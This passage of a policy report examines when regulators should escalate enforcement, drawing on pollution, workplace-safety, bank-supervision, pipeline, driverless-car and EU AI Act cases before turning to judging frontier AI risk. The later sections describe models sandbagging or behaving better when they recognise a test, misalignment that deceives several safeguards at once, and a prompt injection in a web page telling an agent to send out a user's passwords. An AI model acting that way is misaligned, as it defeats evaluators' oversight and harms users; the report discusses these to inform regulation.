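The industry later tightened the scheme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that a defender of Responsible Care pointed to a mandatory security programme "with third-party verification". King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that industry schemes can work if campaign groups or the threat of regulation discipline the members and someone impartial checks on them.

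### When companies keep their promises

Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor penalties, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two it needed more. Short and Toffel (2010) come closer to an answer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when facilities that had promised to police themselves then improved their practices and compliance.

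Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to keep it.

The first two findings are compatible because surveillance and threats affect a promise differently. A manager who volunteers a commitment may well believe in it, and regular inspections then keep the company to it and reassure the manager that rivals aren't cheating. A manager who signs to avoid a penalty has already achieved that by signing. A simpler explanation is that the facilities that promised without a threat were more willing to begin with. Short and Toffel could not assign promises at random, so an official should not assume that removing a threat would make a reluctant company sincere.

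This complicates the common government strategy of threatening to legislate in order to extract a pledge from companies. The threat may bring in more signatures, but they will be worth less unless someone then checks what the companies do. By contrast, the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 faced little immediate danger of a federal law, so some of them may have meant what they signed, but no inspectorate was watching them or their competitors.

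The finding about poor compliers matters most for deciding when to escalate, because officials often seek pledges to get the worst companies to comply, and those companies are the least likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of companies' better motives but cannot replace enforcement that deters.

### What an inspection achieves

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than uninspected ones, and a simple comparison of the two can make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without an inspection, so comparing injuries before and after an inspection can make it look more effective than it was.

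From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. The improvement lasted for at least the five years studied.

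They found no sign that inspections hurt the businesses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had failed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their estimates of the effect on employment, payroll and sales were all close to zero or slightly positive. The sales estimate was imprecise, however, compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent.

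This study is the strongest evidence in the field that enforcement can prevent harm, because inspections were assigned at random. But it applies to small firms with a single site, and it compared an inspection with no inspection, not a mild sanction with a severe one. It also doesn't show whether the improvement came from orders to fix violations, from what inspectors told managers, or from managers paying more attention. Nor does it measure any effect on firms that behaved better because they feared an inspection.

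Random selection may be a poor way for a regulator to choose which sites to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for some factories, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and, as Blundell and colleagues note, the extra inspections did not drive factories out of business. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections the regulator chose freely cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, because the regulator knew something about which factories were likely to be the worst polluters. An AI regulator would need comparable knowledge to choose its targets as well, and a new office may not have it.

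Levine also described how official figures can mislead. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, because companies had started recording injuries they used to leave out. Levine and colleagues therefore took their injury counts from insurance claims, which companies have the same reason to file whether or not an inspector visits. A regulator that begins to enforce incident reporting for frontier AI should expect the count to rise at first, and should not treat the rise as evidence that the new rule has failed.

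The other problem is that voluntary programmes may admit only firms that already have good records. The US safety agency pointed out that workplaces in its voluntary protection scheme had far fewer injuries than average, but the scheme admits only workplaces with below-average injury rates. Levine asked the committee to imagine that a hundred firms adopt the scheme's methods and that the methods do nothing. After two years some firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have a good record and a history of improvement, although the scheme achieved nothing. The same could happen with a government list of AI companies praised for meeting their safety commitments, if companies are listed only after they have met them.

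### Evidence from AI companies

Nobody has yet measured enforcement of AI law in this way. The closest thing to an overview is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people working on fairness, transparency, safety and similar matters at companies that develop or use AI. The review found that staff have become more aware of these issues, the work has become more routine and companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines, but staff still often lack training, organisational support and tools that fit their daily work. A company can therefore have a full set of responsible-AI documents but few people able to act on them, which is how symbolic compliance might begin.

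In the review, Deng and colleagues also advise governments to write workable rules that hold companies to account for substance rather than procedure. They want policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation", meaning that companies will start hiring and organising for a law before it applies. If so, part of a law's benefit comes before it takes effect, and a government that announces a law and then drops it loses that benefit.

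The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on pollution. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews are a good way to learn why a policy gets ignored, but people may overstate the quality of their employer's safety work, and few can say what the company would have done if no law were coming. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry unusually well but also have a stake in its reputation. The search ended in August 2025, a year before the EU could enforce its duties for general-purpose models, so the studies could not show how developers behave once those duties are enforceable.

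*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) uses game theory to model a race in which developers can take safety risks to get ahead. In the model, punishing every risky developer sometimes makes society worse off, because it also suppresses innovation that would have been worth the risk. The alternative is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and to punish only signatories that break it. This leads to good outcomes in every version of a short race in the paper, whether other developers or an institution impose the penalty.

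The result is deduced from assumptions about how developers behave, not from observing them. It does fit what happened to Responsible Care, where firms could sign and then do little without losing anything. A law that held companies to their own published safety frameworks would resemble the modelled scheme if publishing one remained voluntary. But the most reckless developer could decline to sign, and Short and Toffel's findings on poor compliers are a reason not to rely on it to volunteer.

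### From frequent breaches to rare disasters

Blundell and colleagues analyzed about 2.4 million quarterly observations of plants, and Levine and colleagues studied hundreds of workplaces where injuries were common. Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a handful of developers, and the harms that most worry officials are rare or have never happened.

A made-up example shows how much this limits what anyone can learn. Suppose six developers each have a severe incident once every ten years on average, and a new law halves that rate. Over five years, we would expect three incidents without the law and 1.5 with it. If incidents occur independently, there is still about a one in five chance that three or more happen under the law, which would make it look useless. If the law did nothing, there would be about the same chance of seeing at most one incident and concluding that it had worked. An effect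 of 9 percent, like the one in California, would be impossible to detect.

King and Lenox faced the same problem with chemical accidents. They judged accidents too rare to reveal much about a firm, so they measured routine emissions instead. An AI regulator could similarly count lesser events, such as agents acting without permission during tests or developers skipping an evaluation. These counts are useful to the extent that the events share causes with severe harm. For example, a company that loses track of its agents in testing may well lose track of them after release. On-time reporting may be a less useful measure, because a company can become very good at it while its model weights remain easy to steal.

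It will also be harder to compare AI developers that sign a safety pledge with those that don't. King and Lenox could judge a pledge in the chemical industry because most firms had not signed it and a separate law required signatories and non-signatories to report their emissions. They remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If all the main AI developers sign the same accord, there will be no non-signatories to compare them with, and if only signatories report, they will decide what to report and how. A government that prefers to keep safety commitments voluntary therefore still has a reason to make reporting compulsory, since otherwise it may never find out whether the commitments work.

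The size of the effects should not carry over to AI developers at all. An average fine of $8,050 a quarter may worry a factory manager but would be negligible for a frontier developer, and the 164 percent estimate depends on how repair costs vary among American industrial plants. The reasoning behind escalation carries over better, at least for duties that come up often. Escalation helped most when costs differed in ways the regulator could not observe, and developers surely differ in this way in how much a delay costs them. A regulator can see late incident reports, incomplete test records and missed audit deadlines, penalise them lightly at first, and penalise them more heavily if they continue.

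These studies contain almost no direct evidence about breaches that could cause a disaster the first time, because they covered harms that recur. Even in air pollution, though, some violations, such as failing to obtain a required construction permit, led to high priority status on the first offence rather than milder treatment. The EPA had written the criteria down in advance, so a plant could know which violations would be treated this way.

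## Regulators that acted too late or too early

Most evidence on when regulators escalate before a disaster comes from official inquiries into single cases. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors escalated too late against a single firm. In the cases of American pipelines, driverless cars and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, governments had to decide when to impose binding rules on a whole industry.

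### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and the start-ups began to draw down their accounts. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. California closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC estimated that the failure cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

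The Federal Reserve, Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work in April 2023 and found that examiners had known about many of the bank's weaknesses for years. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings (written demands to fix a problem) when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. If a bank doesn't respond to a finding, supervisors can take informal action, such as a memorandum in which the bank commits to specific repairs, and then formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order or a fine.

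The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the findings for each year in GAO's *Bank Supervision* (March 2024). Added together, its figures for ordinary and urgent findings look like this:

| Findings issued to the bank | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (to March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 10 | 14 | 9 | 19 | 15 | 1 |
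| Liquidity or risk management | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

In November 2021 examiners issued six findings on the bank's liquidity, its ability to find cash when customers want it, and judged the problems "foundational". They left its liquidity rating at satisfactory or better, partly because they had given it a good rating in July and wondered whether it would be reasonable to change it so soon. In May 2022 they issued three more findings, on governance and risk management. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own stress test, which estimates whether it could survive a period of heavy withdrawals. At the time, the bank and its supervisors called the shortfall an "operational" matter. The Fed's reviewers later concluded that it broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action.

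Supervisors first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They had started work on a memorandum the month before, but still hadn't delivered it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

Interest rate risk got even less attention. The bank had exceeded its own limits on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in three successive annual examinations but issued no finding until November 2022. In April 2022 managers dealt with one breach of the limit by changing the assumptions in their model, which did not reduce the risk. An AI developer that designs its own capability evaluations could similarly change an evaluation so that its model no longer crosses a threshold in its safety framework.

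### Why nobody escalated in time

Part of the delay came from the bank's growth. The Fed supervises banks in groups by size, and this one moved into the group for large banks in February 2021. Its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20, but the new team needed time to learn about the bank and inherited good ratings from the old one. The rules also gave the bank a long transition before the stricter standards applied. A regulator of frontier developers has to expect the same problem, since a company's models may improve greatly while supervisors are still assessing the previous ones.

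Responsibility was also unclear. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had the authority to change ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from Fed staff in Washington. In the summary of its review, the Federal Reserve called the approach "too deliberative" and too focused on collecting more evidence. It also blamed a policy change after 2018 that lowered requirements for banks of this size and raised the burden of proof on supervisors.

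To overcome this kind of hesitation, American law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, falls below set thresholds. The thresholds never applied here, because at the end of 2022 the bank's parent company reported a capital ratio of 12 percent, higher than the average for banks of similar size. Accounting rules let the bank leave most of the fall in its bonds' value out of that figure as long as it did not sell them. Once withdrawals forced it to sell, it had to take the loss within days. Capital was the wrong measure for this failure, and GAO had been warning since the 1990s that capital tends to deteriorate later than other signs of trouble.

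GAO asked Congress to consider adding thresholds based on other measures, such as interest rate risk or poor management. It also recommended that the Fed specify more precisely when examiners should escalate. The Fed's procedures listed ten factors for examiners to consider, including the number of open findings, but didn't specify how many open findings should trigger escalation. Fed officials accepted the recommendation, though they defended the vagueness by saying that examiners need discretion when new risks appear. FDIC officials saw merit in the extra thresholds but warned that the measures relevant to past crises might miss the next one. Both points apply strongly to AI, where the next dangerous capability may not resemble the last. But the examiners in this case already had plenty of discretion, and they used it to delay escalation.

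Signature Bank in New York failed two days later, after a similar history. The FDIC had made recommendations in 2018 to improve the bank's liquidity planning, and some were still open in 2023. The agency took enforcement action one day before the bank closed. It has since told examiners to consider escalating any serious concern that stays open beyond one examination cycle. Under that guidance, examiners would have considered escalating the concerns at Signature in 2019.

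### Too many minor findings, or too little force?

Since 2025 the bank's failure has become an argument for narrower supervision. The Fed's current head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, wants examiners to spend less time on paperwork and more on risks that could sink a bank. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows staff to issue a finding on safety grounds only if a problem has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm". Enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, which the memo defines as substantially higher than significant. Examiners can raise lesser problems as suggestions, which banks may ignore.

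The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, put a similar standard into a regulation that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Fed did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains. The agencies' text of the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), cites Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to focus on material financial risks.

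GAO's figures partly support this argument. Only 15 of the 68 findings the bank received concerned liquidity or risk management, and a manager facing dozens of demands may not see which matter most. The other findings were not necessarily trivial, though, since the Fed counted governance and technology among the core areas of concern. The Fed's Inspector General also recommended supervisory plans with "a timely focus on salient risks" (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

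Michael Barr, who held Bowman's post when the bank failed, interprets the same review differently. He responded in February 2025 that the Inspector General had found that the bank had too few examiners and that they had too little experience with large, complex banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Those findings would call for more staff, but the Fed planned to cut its supervision division by 30 percent by the end of 2026, according to RegReport's *Fed's Barr warns of 'real dangers' from weakened bank supervision* (2025).

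A second review has not settled the matter. The Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling, to re-examine the failure, saying that its own staff had written the 2023 review quickly and with a limited scope. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the exercise might be meant to shift blame away from deregulation. The first findings, in September 2026, did reject deregulation as the explanation and instead blamed a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among supervisors, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. But these findings reassess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so they are a new reading of old evidence. Even so, the two sides partly agree. Bowman said that supervisors "knew,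 or should have known" about the risks a year before the collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), and Barr's review had also found that they knew a great deal and hesitated.

Examiners would have found the new standard easier to meet in late 2022 than in November 2021, when Silicon Valley Bank still had time to repair itself. By late 2022 the fall in the value of its bonds had wiped out nearly all of the bank's capital on paper. One of the tests in the Fed's memo is whether a bank would still be well capitalised if it valued its assets at market prices, and Silicon Valley Bank would almost certainly have failed it. In November 2021 interest rates were close to zero and deposits had been pouring in. An examiner who had found only poor planning for a cash shortage would have struggled to show a significant probability of significant harm. Critics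 told the OCC and FDIC that weak procedures are an early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match their experience as supervisors.

Anyone who enforces safety frameworks for frontier AI will face the same choice. Before a serious incident, a regulator can see little except weaknesses in procedure, such as a skipped test or a vague plan for containing a model. A regulator allowed to act only when harm is probable will annoy companies less but will usually act later.

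### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for searching airline passengers, has also been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. It could legally issue binding directives without the usual public consultation when security required it, but for pipelines it chose voluntary guidelines, backed by reviews that companies could decline.

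In December 2018, more than two years before the Colonial Pipeline attack, GAO publicly warned that TSA's voluntary approach to pipeline security was weak and recommended remedies. The guidelines asked companies to identify their critical facilities but did not define the term clearly, and at least 34 of the 100 largest pipeline systems had identified none. TSA's pipeline branch had shrunk to one employee in 2014, and although it had since grown, few of its staff understood cybersecurity.

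On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the East Coast. They had used a stolen password to get into an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. The company shut the pipeline down for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. A congressional hearing that June established that Colonial had put off a voluntary cybersecurity review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which the company blamed on the pandemic and an office move.

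TSA issued its first binding directive within three weeks of the attack. It required operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, name a contact the government could reach at any time, and compare their defences with the old guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 went much further, requiring specific technical measures by set dates.

Operators soon complained that TSA had copied these measures from office computing. A company can install a security update on a laptop overnight, but updating the equipment that controls pipeline pressure may require a shutdown, and a mistake could be dangerous. Some deadlines were also too short. In July 2022 TSA replaced the technical directive with one that set goals, such as separating office networks from control systems so that an attack on one cannot stop the other. Each operator now proposes its own plan for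 meeting the goals, which becomes binding once TSA approves it. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

TSA thus made both errors within about a year. It acted too late by leaving basic precautions voluntary after the 2018 warning, although nobody can be sure that a binding rule would have closed that account. It acted too early with the July 2021 directive, which bound companies to measures before TSA had worked out which ones suited pipelines. The late error helped cause the early one, because an agency that has spent years preparing a rule doesn't have to write one in the weeks after a disaster. The reporting duty needed much less correction. TSA extended the deadline from 12 hours to 24 and left the rest largely unchanged.

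### Driverless cars and the Cruise crash

The American road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also began with guidance for automated driving. From 2017 it invited companies to publish voluntary assessments of how they handled a dozen safety topics, but it did not evaluate them. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In November 2019 the federal board that investigates transport accidents recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, but NHTSA did not follow the recommendation.

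In June 2021 NHTSA ordered more than a hundred companies to report crashes. If a crash involved a death, a hospital visit, a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployment or a vehicle being towed, the company had to report it within one day of learning of it and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA already had the power to demand information about possible defects, so it needed no new statute. The order set no standard for safe driving, but it let the agency find out what was happening while it decided whether it needed one.

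The duty was tested on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and steered the taxi to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The company's lawyers later found that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. At those meetings Cruise played a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Its early written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

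Cruise filed the reports that the reporting order required, but they were incomplete, so the order did not by itself reveal what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and only then obtained the full video. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The order still mattered because it made leaving out the dragging an offence, whereas under the voluntary assessments Cruise could have left it out without breaking any reporting rule. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 for its incomplete reports. Later that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and paid another $500,000.

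The fines were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. A federal duty to report and a state power to stop the cars worked together, although no one had designed them to, and an AI regulator would need both.

NHTSA has relaxed the order without going back to voluntary reporting. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes and have had to report fewer minor ones, particularly for cars in which a human driver is still in charge.

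### Europe's postponed duties

The EU, by contrast, put detailed duties into law before the technical work behind them was finished. Its AI Act of 2024 contains rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Providers' duties include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

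Providers were supposed to learn from technical standards what these broad duties meant in practice. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the law, much as a British employer can rely on an approved code. The European Commission asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement, which had been due the previous August.

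An amending law then delayed the main duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

On one reading, the law was premature. Legislators set the dates before they knew how long the standards would take. Without the standards, a small company would have had to guess what adequate risk management meant or pay a consultant to do so, and inspectors would have had the same trouble. Under the British factory inspectors' model, nearly every breach would have been of an interpretative standard, which draws the mildest response.

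The other reading is that companies lobbied their way out of the duties. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman promptly ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. Campaign groups pointed out that the law could have applied without the standards, since providers were free to show compliance in another way. Industry experts also do much of the work in standards bodies, so companies that benefit from a delay can help cause it.

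The sequence of events supports the first reading of why some delay was needed. The standards were already late when the executives wrote their letter, and the authorities really were missing. The second reading better explains the form of the delay. The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law fixed the dates instead, so the duties will wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive a year earlier. Fixed dates help companies plan, but they also remove any reward for finishing sooner.

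Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the postponement did. Job applicants and borrowers went without protections they had been promised, and companies that prepared on time spent money earlier than their slower competitors. Companies may also be less inclined to prepare the next time the EU announces a date. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Because that ban covers one well-defined harm, it didn't have to wait for a technical standard on risk management.

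### What recurs

In all three American cases, someone had described the weakness in writing well before the harm or the binding duty: examiners for Silicon Valley Bank, GAO for the pipelines, and accident investigators for driverless cars. More warnings would probably have changed little, because nothing obliged the people who received them to act or to explain why they had not. An AI official could easily accumulate worrying evaluations and incident reports with no duty to respond to them.

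The cases also differ in how quickly a regulator could change course. TSA and NHTSA already had broad powers, so they could bind companies and later amend their orders without waiting for a legislature. The EU had written its dates into a statute and needed another statute to move them. A regulator that already has powers can therefore safely wait longer to use them than a legislature can wait to create them, so the AI Office can wait longer than the US government.

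Reporting requirements lasted better than requirements to adopt particular safeguards. TSA and NHTSA both eased their reporting rules but kept them, while TSA had to rewrite its technical measures and the EU had to postpone duties that depended on unwritten standards. Regulators can ask for facts before they understand a technology well enough to say how companies should run it. However, two agencies are a small sample, and the Cruise case showed that a report is of little use if nobody can check it.

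### Failures that get investigated

These histories are a biased sample because they leave out successes, such as a bank that fixes its problems after a private letter from its examiner. Governments hold inquiries after disasters, and those inquiries nearly always find warnings that someone ignored. In testimony on Silicon Valley Bank published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness observed that when supervision is effective, "it generally succeeds quietly".

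Investigators who study only failed banks can't tell how often escalation would have been needless. Suppose supervisors have serious unresolved findings at 100 of the 1,000 banks they oversee, and over the next few years five banks fail, four of them from that group of 100. Investigators will report that four of the five had ignored clear warnings, and readers will conclude that supervisors should always escalate in such cases. But the other 96 banks with the same warnings survived. Some may have survived because the findings led them to fix their problems, while others would have been fine anyway, and a study of the failures can't show how many were in each group. The comparison with similar banks in the Fed's review, which showed three times the usual number of findings, is more informative than a list of missed warnings, but it doesn't show how many other banks had equally bad records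 and survived.

Rules imposed too early can go unnoticed when no one complains. The pipeline operators' and European companies' cases are well known because they complained loudly, but they had an interest in weaker rules. If a needless duty costs large companies little, they may comply without protest, and no one investigates the smaller competitor that never entered the market. Well-timed rules are just as hard to identify, since an attack that fails because of a precaution may never be noticed. The number of known cases of regulating too early or too late therefore mostly reflects who had a reason to publicise them.

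Regulators can fill part of this gap by recording decisions when they make them. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners who see no need to escalate a repeated or uncorrected serious concern have had to justify that view in writing to regional managers. Over time, these notes will show how often waiting worked as well as how often it failed. The AI Office could do the same whenever it considers using its formal powers over a developer and decides not to, by recording what it knew, what it expected to happen and when it would review the decision.

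## Judging whether a risk is understood

The American pipeline regulator understood the danger reasonably well, but not the remedy, when it wrote the technical rules that it soon had to replace. An official considering whether to turn guidance into law has to judge how well both are understood, because a law can sensibly require a particular safeguard only if someone knows that the safeguard works.

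### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk from uncertainty, though people often use one word for both. Under risk, someone can estimate the odds, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but have no sound basis for estimating how likely it is. Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, also distinguishes ignorance, in which people do not know what the possible outcomes are. For example, the engineers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s could not have estimated the odds of damage to the ozone layer, because nobody suggested the possibility until the 1970s.

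Frontier AI involves all three. When an agent reads web pages for its user, an attacker can hide an instruction in a page telling the agent to send the user's passwords elsewhere. Testers can try thousands of such pages and count how often the agent obeys, so for a given agent and set of attacks, this is a risk in Knight's sense. The estimate becomes less reliable once attackers invent new methods.

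The possibility that a terrorist group will use a model to help make a biological weapon is a case of uncertainty. Experts can describe the outcome in detail, but there have been too few attempts to show how likely it is. Any probability they give is based on their judgement rather than on a record of how often such events happen.

Ignorance is harder to illustrate, since an outcome that someone can name is no longer completely unknown. An official can at best identify areas where surprises are likely, such as how millions of agents from different companies will interact. Another is the training of larger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

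If officials can estimate the odds of a harm, they can compare the expected harm with the cost of preventing it and set a numerical limit. If they can't, they should look for measures that would work tolerably well whether the odds turn out to be high or low. If even the outcomes are unknown, it makes more sense to collect reports of odd behaviour and keep the ability to withdraw a model. A common mistake is to treat an uncertainty as a risk because someone has put a percentage on it.

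Most hazards are a mixture, since researchers may have measured one step towards the harm and be guessing at the next. Six questions help to show which parts anyone understands:

1. Is there a causal path from the model to the harm, and has someone tested each step?
2. Does the test measure the thing that people fear?
3. Would the test detect the danger if it were there?
4. Do independent teams with real access agree?
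5. Have earlier predictions come true?
6. Is there a safeguard that is known to reduce the risk?

### The path from model to harm

For a model to help someone carry out a biological attack, it has to give advice that the person could not easily find elsewhere. The person then has to understand the advice, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the result. A test in which a model answers virology questions covers only the beginning of these steps. A test that also has novices attempt the laboratory work with the model's help covers many more of them.

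Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is harder to trace. Anthropic sets out its argument about misalignment as a chain of claims, which makes it easier to check than a general assurance. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about, and it thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

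Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such hidden misalignment did exist. This is the weakest step in its argument, which therefore depends heavily on there being no such misalignment. Anthropic supports the claim that it is absent with its experience of earlier models, its work with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models and its tests of them.

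Another claim in the chain is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it has thought of the pathways that matter. No test can establish this, because the test would have to show that the company has not overlooked anything important.

An official can note whether each step in a chain like this rests on a test, past experience or argument alone. The official can also check whether one failure could break several steps at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. But if a model that deceives one can deceive the others in the same way, all three could fail together close to one time in ten.

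### Tests that measure something else

Developers worry that AI could take over much of AI research and speed it up faster than safety work can follow. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. By then its models scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the results could no longer rule much out. Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

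METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument concerned full automation, so even a perfect survey would not have measured the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

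A test can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not use the results to put an upper limit on what it could do. Instead, METR used the trend from earlier models and some information from Anthropic to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This may well have been right, but an official should give such a forecast less weight than a measured limit.

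### What a clean result is worth

When a test finds no danger, the danger may be absent or the testers may have missed it. They can miss it if they don't give the model the instructions, tools or time it needs to do its best, a problem known as weak elicitation. A determined criminal may try harder than the testers did. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites experiments that found evidence of both behaviours in frontier models. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

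Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model poses a particular danger. The available test detects this danger 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of safe models. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 12 of them and misses 8. Of the 80 safe models, it wrongly flags 4 and clears 76. A model that the test clears therefore still has an 8 in 84 chance of being dangerous, or about 9.5 percent. If the test detected the danger 90 percent of the time, it would miss only 2 of the 20, and that chance would fall to 2 in 78, or about 2.6 percent.

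In general, if *p* is the chance of danger before the test, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With false alarms at 5 percent, the formula gives:

| Detection rate | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
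| 90% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

If a test flags dangerous models no more often than safe ones, a clean result is no evidence that a model is safe. This would happen if every dangerous model recognised the test and behaved well. Testers might not realise it, because the results would look excellent.

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who starts at 50 percent and sees a clean result from the better test ends up as worried as someone who starts at 20 percent and sees a clean result from the weaker one. Two experts can therefore read the same result correctly and still disagree about whether to release the model. Bad results are more informative. With a starting estimate of 20 percent, 12 of the 16 models flagged by even the weaker test are dangerous, so a flag raises the estimate from 20 to 75 percent.

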